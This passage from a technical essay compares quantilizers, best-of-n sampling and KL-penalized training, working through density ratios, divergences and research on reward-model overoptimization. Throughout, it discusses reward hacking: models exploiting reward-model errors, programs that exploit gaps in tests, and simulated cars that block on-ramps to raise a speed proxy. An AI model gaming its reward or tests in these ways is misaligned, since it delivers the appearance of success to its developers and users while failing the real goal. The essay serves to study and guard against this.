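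Selection gets stronger in later rounds because the pool fills up with answers that have already passed one selection. If every round adds as many answers as the first, selection alone lowers q from 0.2 to about 0.067 in the second round and about 0.029 in the third. The largest density ratio rises from 5 to 15 and then to 35. A developer who wanted Taylor's guarantee would therefore have to count the rounds as well as the groups.

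Quark also pools answers to many prompts, whereas Taylor's agent ranks the actions available in one situation. If a prompt rarely leads to toxic answers, most of its answers may end up in the top group, while a provocative prompt may contribute very few. The selection is then much milder for the first prompt than for the second.

Other developers select separately for each prompt. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person writes a comment on a model's answer, and the model generates several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best takes the comment into account, and the developers train the model on the selected revisions. This combination of best-of-n and training on the results is now often called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. The paper's practical reason for selecting is that revisions vary in quality.

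Taylor proposed sampling from the top fraction to make a maximizer optimize less, whereas these researchers used the top fraction to make an imitator optimize more. Both approaches can produce the same policy, but someone who wants better answers has no particular reason to stop at a moderate q, and repeated rounds like Quark's make it easy to continue.

### Reasoning models without a KL penalty

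Current guides to training on human preferences still include the KL penalty, sometimes built into the training formula instead of added as a separate term. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), for example, trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, it adjusts the model to increase the preferred answer's density ratio relative to the rejected answer's, using a frozen reference model as the base distribution.

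In DPO, the parameter β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the reference model. Lambert describes β as setting the KL divergence itself, balancing distance from the reference model against optimization, but strictly it does not fix that distance. In the reinforcement-learning runs of 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β could end up at quite different distances, which is why they sometimes adjusted it during training.

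Many recipes for *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (March 2025) is an influential example. It trains on questions with known correct answers. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and DAPO credits each answer according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. DAPO skips any question that the model gets right every time or wrong every time, because the group then has no mix of right and wrong answers to compare.

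Developers probably felt able to remove the KL penalty largely because the training problems had known answers. A check against the correct answer is much harder to exploit than a reward model. A reasoning model also has to write very differently from its starting model, so penalizing every departure would hinder the training.

DAPO drops the penalty on total distance but still discourages large changes in a single update, a restraint that descends from trust-region methods. Ziegler and colleagues had used both restraints, the second through their training algorithm, PPO. DAPO divides the probability of each *token* (a word or part of a word) by its probability before the update. Once this ratio passes a limit, raising it further does not improve the training objective. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) gives DAPO's upper limit as 1.28.

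DAPO's cap resembles Taylor's cap on the density ratio, but it compares the model with a recent version of itself instead of a fixed base distribution. If one update makes each token of a 20-token answer 1.28 times as likely, the whole answer becomes about 140 times as likely, and the next update starts from that new probability. DAPO's formula doesn't limit the total increase. Taylor had warned that ratios multiply in the same way when an agent quantilizes many decisions separately.

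Other researchers soon followed DAPO in removing the KL term. *UloRL* (2025) does so in a method for training models to produce very long outputs. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO for all of the reinforcement learning that trains its models to write programs, test them and fix the bugs. Leading companies may train their own models differently from these published methods.

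The 2026 paper also explains an advantage of DAPO's limits, which allow larger increases in probability than decreases. When a model produces a rare success, such as a bug fix that passes every test, DAPO can reinforce it strongly. A quantilizer instead keeps a high-scoring action fairly rare if it is rare under the base distribution, because the score may be wrong. DAPO's approach makes sense if programs that pass the tests actually work, but if the tests have gaps, training will reinforce a rare program that exploits one just as strongly.

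Some researchers want to keep a divergence term for a different reason, which is that reinforcement learning can make a model's answers much less varied. *The Choice of Divergence* proposes to prevent this by changing how training measures distance. One option is *forward KL*, which averages over the base distribution's answers instead of the new model's, so it grows when the model stops giving answers it used to give. In the boat example, an agent that always circles has an ordinary KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the human players, but its forward KL is infinite because it never stays on the course.

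Jaques and colleagues also gave variety as one reason for their penalty in 2016. Forward KL preserves variety well, but it offers little protection against rare, harmful actions. A model can make one very rare answer thousands of times more likely while its forward KL stays small, if it keeps giving all its other old answers at only slightly lower rates.

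## Quantilization, best-of-n and KL penalties compared mathematically

Quantilizers, best-of-n sampling and KL penalties all start from a base distribution γ and make high-scoring actions likelier. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, wrote best-of-n and KL-penalized training in one common form, and a quantilizer fits it too:

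π(*a*) = γ(*a*) · w(*a*)

All three methods multiply an action's base probability by a weight w(*a*) that depends only on how well the action scores. This weight is the density ratio of the new distribution to the base distribution, and the methods differ in how they set it.

### Three weights

U(*a*) is the proxy reward of an action *a*, and F(*a*) is its rank, the probability that a random draw from γ scores no higher. The median action has a rank of 0.5 and the best action has a rank of 1. We assume for now that no two actions tie.

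| Method | Weight w(*a*) |
|---|---|
| q-quantilizer | 1/q if F(*a*) is above 1 − q, otherwise 0 |
| Best-of-n | n · F(*a*)ⁿ⁻¹ |
| KL-penalized optimum | exp(U(*a*)/β) / Z |

The quantilizer's row restates Taylor's definition. In best-of-n, an action is selected if it is one of the n draws and the other n − 1 all score lower. The others all score lower with probability F(*a*)ⁿ⁻¹, and the action could be any of the n draws, so its weight is nF(*a*)ⁿ⁻¹. With n = 10, the weight is 10 for the best action, about 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median, so best-of-10 resembles a quantilizer with a gradual cut-off.

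The last row is the policy that training with a KL penalty would reach if it worked perfectly. β is the penalty weight, and Z is the average of exp(U/β) under γ, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best one, call it π\* and compare it with any policy π. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π\*, averaging under π and rearranging gives:

(average U under π) − β · KL(π‖γ) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

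The left side is the objective that training is meant to maximize. On the right, only the last term depends on π. That term is zero when π equals π\* and lowers the total otherwise.

### KL divergences and largest ratios

Every action that a quantilizer takes has a density ratio of 1/q, so the average logarithm of that ratio is ln(1/q), or 2.30 nats for q = 0.1.

For best-of-n, the logarithm of the ratio is ln n + (n − 1) · ln F(*a*). The average of ln F(*a*) for the highest-scoring of n draws is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.40 nats for n = 10.

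*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound, because real language models have a finite set of answers and can draw the same one twice. Its example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-1,000 almost always returns the better answer, which makes that answer about twice as likely as before, so the true KL divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91.

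Beirami and colleagues also found that the formula is a close approximation when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one. Long answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers may not. When they don't, a chart that relies on the formula will exaggerate how far best-of-n has moved from the base model.

Even with ties, the largest ratio is never above n, because best-of-n can choose an action only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n · γ(*a*). The same bound would hold if someone deliberately picked the worst draw.

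The KL-penalized optimum has no such limit if proxy rewards can be arbitrarily high. If they have a maximum, the density ratio is at most exp((maximum U − average U)/β). When the best action scores one point above the average and β is 0.05, this limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

| Method | KL divergence | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| q-quantilizer | ln(1/q) | 1/q |
| Best-of-n | At most ln n − (n − 1)/n | n |
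| KL-penalized optimum | Depends on the scores | Unlimited if the scores are |

Taylor's cost guarantee requires only a cap on the density ratio, so it also applies to best-of-n, whose expected hidden cost is at most n times that of the base distribution. Developers who use best-of-n therefore have a version of her guarantee, even if they don't know her work. The guarantee is weak at large n, though. OpenAI's 2020 summarization tests went up to n = 2,048, where the expected cost could be up to 2,048 times that of the base distribution.

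The KL-penalized optimum doesn't have quantilization's guarantee in general. With bounded rewards, the factor in the bound is finite, but a factor of 485 million is too large to be useful.

A quantilizer that works by sampling has exactly the same guarantee as an ideal one. Suppose the agent draws 100 actions from γ and picks one at random from the best ten. A harmful action *a* comes up 100 · γ(*a*) times on average, and the agent picks each draw with a probability of at most one tenth. The agent is therefore at most 10 times as likely to take *a* as it would be under γ, which is also the bound for an ideal 0.1-quantilizer.

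Gui and colleagues trained a network to imitate best-of-n, using the best and worst of several answers, which avoids drawing n answers for every question. Such a network only approximates the best-of-n distribution, and its errors can make it exceed the cap, as they could in Carey's game-playing agents. All these factors apply to a single choice and can multiply over many choices, as Taylor had warned about quantilizers.

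### An action with a probability of one in a million

If a harmful action has a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution γ, a 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-10 each choose it with probability at most one in 100,000, however high the action's proxy reward.

The quantilizer's KL divergence is 2.30 nats. Another policy with the same KL divergence can take the harmful action about 20 percent of the time. Let it take the action with probability *p* and otherwise choose as γ would. Apart from a negligible term, its KL divergence is:

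*p* · ln(*p*/0.000001) + (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.2, the first part is 0.2 × 12.2 = 2.44 and the second is −0.18, for a total of 2.26 nats. Raising *p* to 0.203 increases the total to 2.30. The harmful action is then 203,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, but the first part is only the logarithm of that ratio, 12.2, multiplied by 0.203.

The KL-penalized optimum is a policy of exactly this kind if the harmful action has the highest proxy reward and all other actions score the same. The odds of the harmful action are then one in a million times exp(lead/β), where the lead is how far it outscores the rest:

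| Lead in proxy reward | Probability of the harmful action | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5β | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 10β | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 12.45β | 20% | 2.30 |
| 16β | 90% | 12.1 |

Under the 0.1-quantilizer, the probability stays at or below 0.001 percent in every row.

A lead of 12.45β can be small. With the β of 0.05 that OpenAI used for summaries, it is 0.62 points, which corresponds to odds of roughly 1.9 to 1 that a labeller prefers the answer. So if the reward model wrongly predicted odds of about two to one in favour of an awful answer, perfect training could raise that answer's probability from one in a million to one in five.

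This example is harsher than most real cases, where a KL penalty permits the bad outcome but doesn't make it likely. If harmless answers with the same lead are a thousand times more common under γ, they will receive nearly all of the extra probability, and the harmful answer will remain rare. Training also reinforces only the answers that the model writes, and a run of a few hundred thousand answers might never include this one.

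Limiting the KL divergence does provide a guarantee of its own, but a weak one. The probability of any harmful event is at most:

(KL + ln 2) / ln(1/base probability)

For 2.30 nats and a base probability of one in a million, this is about 22 percent, close to the 20 percent in the example. If the designers improve the base distribution until the harmful action has a probability of one in a trillion, the quantilizer's bound falls by the same factor of a million, to one in 100 billion. But a policy with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats could still take the action about 9 percent of the time.

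In experiments with chatbots, Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that the measured KL divergence did not reflect. They noted that policies with the same divergence may behave in radically different ways. Developers also have to estimate the divergence from a limited number of samples, and training that optimizes against this estimate may exploit its errors.

### What the cap costs

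Capping density ratios reduces the proxy reward that can be achieved. Suppose scores under γ are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations above the average.

The KL-penalized optimum then shifts the distribution upwards by 1/β without changing its shape, and its KL divergence is half the square of the shift. A KL divergence of 2.30 nats therefore allows a shift of √(2 × 2.30) = 2.15 standard deviations. The top tenth of a normal distribution, from which a 0.1-quantilizer chooses, averages only 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.

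The last column of the table gives the chance of taking an action that scores at least five standard deviations above average:

| Policy | KL (nats) | Largest ratio | Average proxy reward | Chance of an extreme score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 10 | 1.54 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.30 | 10 | 1.75 | 1 in 350,000 |
| Best-of-26 | 2.30 | 26 | 1.98 | 1 in 130,000 |
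| KL-penalized optimum | 2.30 | Unlimited | 2.15 | 1 in 460 |

The quantilizer has the lowest proxy reward of the policies at 2.30 nats. Its reward is still higher than that of best-of-10, which has the same largest ratio, because best-of-10 picks a mediocre action when all ten draws are weak. An agent that picks at random from the best ten of 100 draws gets about 1.73, nearly as much as the ideal quantilizer, but it has to draw ten times as many actions as best-of-10.

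The KL-penalized optimum scores 0.4 standard deviations higher than the quantilizer on the proxy, and it takes actions with extreme scores about 750 times as often. The higher score is worth having if those actions are as good as they look, but if their scores are mostly errors in the proxy, part of the advantage in the table is not real. Later research on heavy-tailed errors found cases in which the advantage disappears altogether.

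Gui and colleagues compared policies by *win rate* rather than proxy reward, where win rate is how often a policy's answer beats a fresh draw from the base model. For continuous scores, best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time. They also derived the policy with the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence, and best-of-n's win rate was never more than one percentage point below that maximum. At 2.30 nats, best-of-n and the optimal policy both win about 96 percent of the time and a 0.1-quantilizer wins 95 percent, so the quantilizer's cap lowers the win rate by only about one percentage point.

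That ideal policy's weights are proportional to exp(*c* · F(*a*)), so a KL penalty would produce the same policy if developers replaced each raw score with its rank. A rank can't exceed 1, which limits the weight any action can have. At 2.30 nats, *c* and the largest density ratio are both about 27. Developers who prefer KL penalties could therefore get a version of Taylor's guarantee, at least at the optimum, by training on ranks.

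### When best-of-n approaches the KL-penalized optimum

Best-of-n is crude, but in experiments it has often gained at least as much reward as reinforcement learning for the same KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) looked for a theoretical explanation in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*.

They studied a language model that draws each token independently from the same distribution. The reward of an answer is the sum of the rewards of its tokens. They limited the KL-constrained optimum to δ nats of KL divergence per token, and for best-of-n they set n = exp(*m*δ), where *m* is the length of the answer in tokens.

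The proof relies on the fact that only one policy gets the highest average reward within a given KL budget. Any policy that stays within the budget and gets nearly that reward must be close to this optimal policy. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most ln n, which equals the budget *m*δ, and its average reward per token approaches the optimal policy's as answers get longer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy, divided by answer length, falls to zero.

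At 0.1 nats per token, this requires about 22,000 draws for a 100-token answer and about 5 × 10²¹ for a 500-token answer. A small numerical test in the same paper, using randomly generated distributions and n up to 1,000, is more relevant to practice. When there were over 1,000 possible outcomes, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum never exceeded 0.01 nats.

In real text, each word depends on earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extended the theorem to models in which the next token depends on a limited number of previous tokens. The reward can now depend on neighbouring stretches of text, so it can penalize repetition, for example. The conclusion about the divergence per token is the same as before.

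They also worked out when the two policies are identical for a single choice, without taking any limit. This requires F(*a*)ⁿ⁻¹ to be proportional to exp(U(*a*)/β), which they proved happens only if scores have a maximum and the shortfall from that maximum is exponentially distributed with mean (n − 1)β. Normal scores don't satisfy this, which is why best-of-26 and the KL-penalized optimum had different averages in the table.

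Exact equality also requires a continuous range of actions, but the two policies can be nearly equal without one. For 100 equally likely outputs with suitable scores and n = 10, the approximation gives a KL divergence between them of about 0.000016 nats.

### Similar averages, different tails

Neither theorem implies that best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum are equally safe. Suppose that best-of-10 takes the one-in-a-million action once in 100,000 decisions, and another policy takes it once in 100 but otherwise behaves the same way. The KL divergence of best-of-10 from the other policy is then only about 0.01 nats, because it is an average over best-of-10's decisions, which rarely include that action.

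Dividing the divergence by the length of the answer hides even more. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, and the theorems would allow the total to keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the length.

Yang and colleagues compare best-of-n with the KL-constrained optimum in a toy model with three tokens. The tokens have base probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 percent, and the rarest has the highest reward. With answers of ten tokens and a KL budget of 0.11 nats per token, which corresponds to n = 3, best-of-3 raises the rarest token's share from 20 percent to about 30 percent, and the KL-constrained optimum raises it to 39 percent.

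The highest-scoring answer repeats the best token ten times. Its base probability is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Best-of-3 makes it three times as likely, while the KL-constrained optimum makes it (0.389/0.2)¹⁰ times as likely, which is about 780. If that answer were an exploit, the KL-constrained optimum would be about 260 times as likely as best-of-3 to produce it.

Yang and colleagues proved their result only for typical behaviour. They conjectured that the probabilities of untypical rewards would also shrink at the same rate under both methods as answers get longer. Their example seems to refute this. For an answer of length *m*, best-of-n gives the repetitive answer a probability of at most n · 0.2ᵐ, which is about 0.22ᵐ. The optimum gives it about 0.39ᵐ, so the ratio between the two probabilities grows with every added token.

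Developers can combine some of the advantages of best-of-n and KL penalties with *soft best-of-n*, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. The agent draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(U/β), instead of always taking the best. The method approaches the KL-penalized optimum as n grows, and becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero.

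Soft best-of-n still chooses only from its n draws, so it can multiply an action's probability by at most n. With 100 draws, the one-in-a-million action has a probability of at most one in 10,000, however high its score. Quantilization gives the same type of assurance, though Aminian and colleagues don't present the two methods as related. They found that softening the choice helps against reward overoptimization, especially when the proxy reward is poor.

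### KL penalties as Bayesian inference

The formula for the KL-penalized optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of some evidence and rescales the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret KL-penalized training as a Bayesian update. The original language model is the prior, exp(U/β) is the evidence that an answer is good, and training approximates the updated distribution.

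Korbak and colleagues explain why training needs a KL penalty. Without it, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring answer. They point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward, and would still be undesirable because a language model is supposed to represent a range of possible texts. Their reason differs from Taylor's, since she would not have needed a quantilizer if the reward were perfect. Korbak and colleagues mention that models can exploit flaws in a reward model, but they treat this as a separate problem.

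Their approach also handles yes-or-no evidence. If a chatbot must never curse, developers can set the probability of every answer containing a curse to zero and scale up the others by the same factor. If the requirement is instead that an answer score in the top tenth, the same update produces a 0.1-quantilizer. Best-of-n also fits this approach, as the update for learning that an action outscored n − 1 random draws, which has probability F(*a*)ⁿ⁻¹.

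Seen this way, the methods differ in how strongly the proxy reward counts as evidence. A quantilizer gives the same weight to an action that barely reaches the top tenth as to one with a far higher score. Under the KL-penalized optimum, a lead of 12.45β counts as evidence of about 250,000 to 1, and a longer lead counts as even stronger evidence. That is reasonable if high scores are reliable. Someone who suspects that the very highest scores come from faults in the reward model would want the evidence to level off, as it does under both a quantilizer and best-of-n.

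Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their view offers little help with choosing settings such as β. They also could not explain an experimental finding that the average reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The bell-curve calculation may explain it, since the optimum's gain is √(2 · KL) standard deviations if scores are roughly normal.

The Bayesian result describes the end point of training with an explicit penalty, which developers may never reach. Some stop training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result covers this practice, though it also treats such results as only suggestive of what happens in real training.

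### What Taylor's theorem adds

One forum commenter valued Taylor's optimality theorem more than her general advice to stay near a safe policy. The commenter added that best-of-n and a perfectly trained KL-constrained policy are also optimal, but by other criteria.

Several methods keep a policy close to the base distribution, and which is best depends on what designers limit and what they maximize. Exponential weights give the highest proxy reward under a limit on KL divergence, and a quantilizer gives the highest under a limit on the largest density ratio. Best-of-n is nearly the best choice for win rate at a given KL divergence. An action with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution can end up with a probability of 0.001 percent or 20 percent, depending on how closeness is defined.

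Taylor's theorem gives designers a reason to limit the largest density ratio when they know only the average hidden cost under γ. *When to use quantilization* credits V. Kosoy with framing this as a tradeoff in which quantilizers, as q varies, trace out the whole frontier between proxy reward and guaranteed performance on everything the proxy leaves out. Whatever level of risk designers accept, they should therefore pick some quantilizer.

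The theorem is less useful to someone who knows more than that. In many settings, the worst a chatbot can do is give a rude or long-winded answer, and such answers are neither extremely harmful nor extremely rare under γ. A KL penalty or best-of-n is then usually the better choice. The case for a quantilizer is strongest when a single action could do irreparable damage and is extremely rare under the base distribution.

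## 2022–2026: quantilization and research on reward overoptimization

The formulas for quantilizers, best-of-n and KL penalties show how far each method can move from its base distribution, but not how much the true reward changes as a result. Measuring that change is expensive because people have to judge a great many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a model in place of human judges.

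### A synthetic true reward

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

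The true reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Among 100, its top answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which it scored nearly four times as high as "A sponge" but the gold model rated below average. But results for single questions are noisy. The proxy's top answer among 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly higher than "A sponge".

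Averaged over many questions, the results followed two simple curves. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and A and B for constants fitted separately to each method:

- Best-of-n: true reward = *d* · (A − B · *d*)
- Reinforcement learning: true reward = *d* · (A − B · ln *d*)

The first curve peaks at *d* = A/2B and returns to zero, the base distribution's level, at twice that distance. Doubling *d* quadruples the KL divergence. So if true reward peaks at 2 nats (about best-of-19), the whole gain is lost by 8 nats (about best-of-8,100).

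Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They concede that the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods like DPO, which train no separate reward model.

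Larger reward models had a smaller B, so true reward began to fall only after more optimization. Gao and colleagues attribute B mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization moves the answers away from those the reward model was trained on. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing, whatever their size. Larger language models gained less from optimization than smaller ones, and their true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

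### What the KL penalty did

Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the model reached a higher proxy reward at any given KL divergence, but its true reward at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping it by hand. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

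This finding fits poorly with the usual explanation for the penalty, which OpenAI gave in its InstructGPT paper the same year: that it reduces overoptimization. A penalty that works like early stopping can still reduce overoptimization, but only if developers know when to stop.

The experiments also showed that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change could greatly alter behaviour.

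Their paper cites Taylor's quantilizer paper, along with the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues, in half a sentence on general approaches to reducing overoptimization. They don't describe or test quantilization, but the citation shows that OpenAI researchers working on this problem knew of Taylor's proposal by 2022.

### The curve a quantilizer would probably follow

Nobody ran a quantilizer in these experiments, but the best-of-n curve gives a good idea of how one would have performed, because both methods select answers only by rank. If true reward changes gradually with rank, a q-quantilizer should do about as well on average as best-of-n with n = 1.5/q. For example, when scores are normally distributed, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 15 draws averages 1.74.

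So a quantilizer's true reward should also rise and then fall as q shrinks. If the true reward of best-of-n peaks at n = 19, the quantilizer's should peak at a q of about 0.08. The cap on density ratios limits the damage from any one answer, but it doesn't prevent overoptimization, and someone still has to choose q.

The curve also suggests that Taylor's bound was far too pessimistic for these reward models. Between best-of-10 and best-of-60,000, the bound on hidden cost rises by a factor of 6,000, whereas the loss term in the fitted formula, B · *d*², rises about sevenfold. The proxies made many moderate errors, while Taylor's worst case puts the entire error on one rare answer. However, the gold model is also a language model, so it may share blind spots with the proxies that people do not have.

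### High scores at almost no KL divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if very large errors in the proxy reward are common enough, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base distribution, yet gain no true reward.

Their result depends on the tail of the error, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds *t* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

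The argument uses a policy that usually acts like the base distribution but occasionally takes an action with a proxy reward above a threshold *t*. Taking such actions with probability *c*/*t* adds at least about *c* to the average proxy reward, because each is worth more than *t*. The KL divergence from the base distribution is roughly *c*/*t* times the logarithm of the density ratio for those actions. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks to zero as *t* rises.

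For example, suppose the probability of a proxy reward above *t* is 1/*t*³ under the base distribution, and *c* is 10. Each policy in the table raises the average proxy reward by about 15 points:

| Threshold *t* | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | Density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.15 |
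| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 10 trillion | 0.0003 |

The last policy behaves like the base distribution 99,999 times in 100,000. If true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence cannot change the average true reward much, so nearly all of the 15 points are error. A 0.1-quantilizer could not produce this result because it would take actions scoring above 1,000 at most once in 100 million decisions.

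"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome. In the theorem, true reward ends up no higher than under the base distribution, so the optimization is wasted. The outcome would be disastrous only if the overrated actions were also very harmful.

The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training with a KL penalty might never find one, and they think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both keep growing. They expect more trouble when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A reward with an upper limit rules out the problem, but it can be a bad description of the goal. For example, a trading agent with such a reward has no incentive to account for the size of its biggest gains and losses.

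### Light tails and dependent errors

The conclusion reverses when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if such an error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit.

Independence is a demanding condition, and they give an example of what can happen without it. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores still go mostly to mediocre answers whose errors happened to be large and positive, so choosing only the very highest scores brings the average true reward back to mediocre.

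To see which case applies in practice, they examined two openly available reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 chatbot answers, and the distribution of scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with exceptionally high scores. The best string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

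Heavy tails therefore don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, at least if OpenAI's reward models resembled these. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is dependence between error and true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of training on human feedback.

### Heavy tails and the quantilizer

Another theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* is directly relevant to quantilizers, though the paper doesn't mention them or cite Taylor. The theorem concerns an agent that picks at random among all actions with a proxy reward above a threshold. The paper compares this agent to a satisficer. If the agent picks actions in proportion to their base probabilities, it is also a q-quantilizer, where q is the base probability of exceeding the threshold.

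They proved that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true reward back to the base distribution's level. A quantilizer with a very small q therefore gains nothing either.

In a simplified case, true reward is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A fault in the reward model adds 100 points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality.

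| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a faulty score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.30 | 1% | 1.74 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 4.61 | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.002-quantilizer | 6.21 | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.001-quantilizer | 6.91 | 100% | 0 |
| Best-of-26 | 2.30 | 2.6% | 1.93 |
| KL-penalized optimum | 2.30 | 43% | 0.07 |

At a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, the KL-penalized optimum uses almost all of that divergence to make overrated answers more likely, and gains hardly any true reward. The fault has little effect on the 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-26, because an extra 100 points can't improve an answer's rank by much more than an extra five. But this holds only while q is much larger than the frequency of the fault. At q = 0.001, the reward model has overrated every answer the quantilizer gives.

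### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio. If the logarithm is the problem, an obvious remedy is to use the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus one. Every action a quantilizer takes has a density ratio of 1/q, so the quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1.

The table compares this measure with KL for some of the policies discussed earlier. The last policy takes a one-in-a-million action about 20 percent of the time and otherwise follows the base distribution.

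| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.30 | 9 | 10 |
| Best-of-26 | 2.30 | 12.3 | 26 |
| KL-penalized optimum, normal scores | 2.30 | 99 | Unlimited |
| Rare action at 20 percent | 2.30 | About 41,000 | 203,000 |

Four of these policies have the same KL divergence, but the ones with extreme ratios have a higher chi-squared divergence than the ones with moderate ratios. A policy with a chi-squared divergence of 9 can take a one-in-a-million action at most 0.3 percent of the time. The limit is about 20 percent for a policy with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer, and 0.001 percent for the quantilizer itself. A limit on chi-squared is thus much stricter than a limit on KL, but looser than Taylor's cap. This comparison follows from the definitions and does not appear in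 any of the papers on chi-squared penalties discussed here.

A chi-squared limit also controls errors in both directions. Moving from the base distribution to a new policy can change the average error by at most:

√(chi-squared divergence) × standard deviation of the error under the base distribution

For a 0.1-quantilizer, that is three standard deviations. This partly answers Carey's most discouraging result, that only exact imitation has a guarantee when hidden losses and hidden benefits are both unlimited. Carey assumed a limit only on the average of what the proxy leaves out. If designers can also limit how much the omitted part varies under the base distribution, a quantilizer has a guarantee again.

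### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a theory of reward hacking on this kind of bound. A designer who wants shorter commutes might reward a self-driving car for the average speed of traffic, because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes when humans are driving. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy as a score that has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left everyone on the ramps stuck.

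Their theorem puts a floor under the gain in true reward, with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · chi-squared divergence)]

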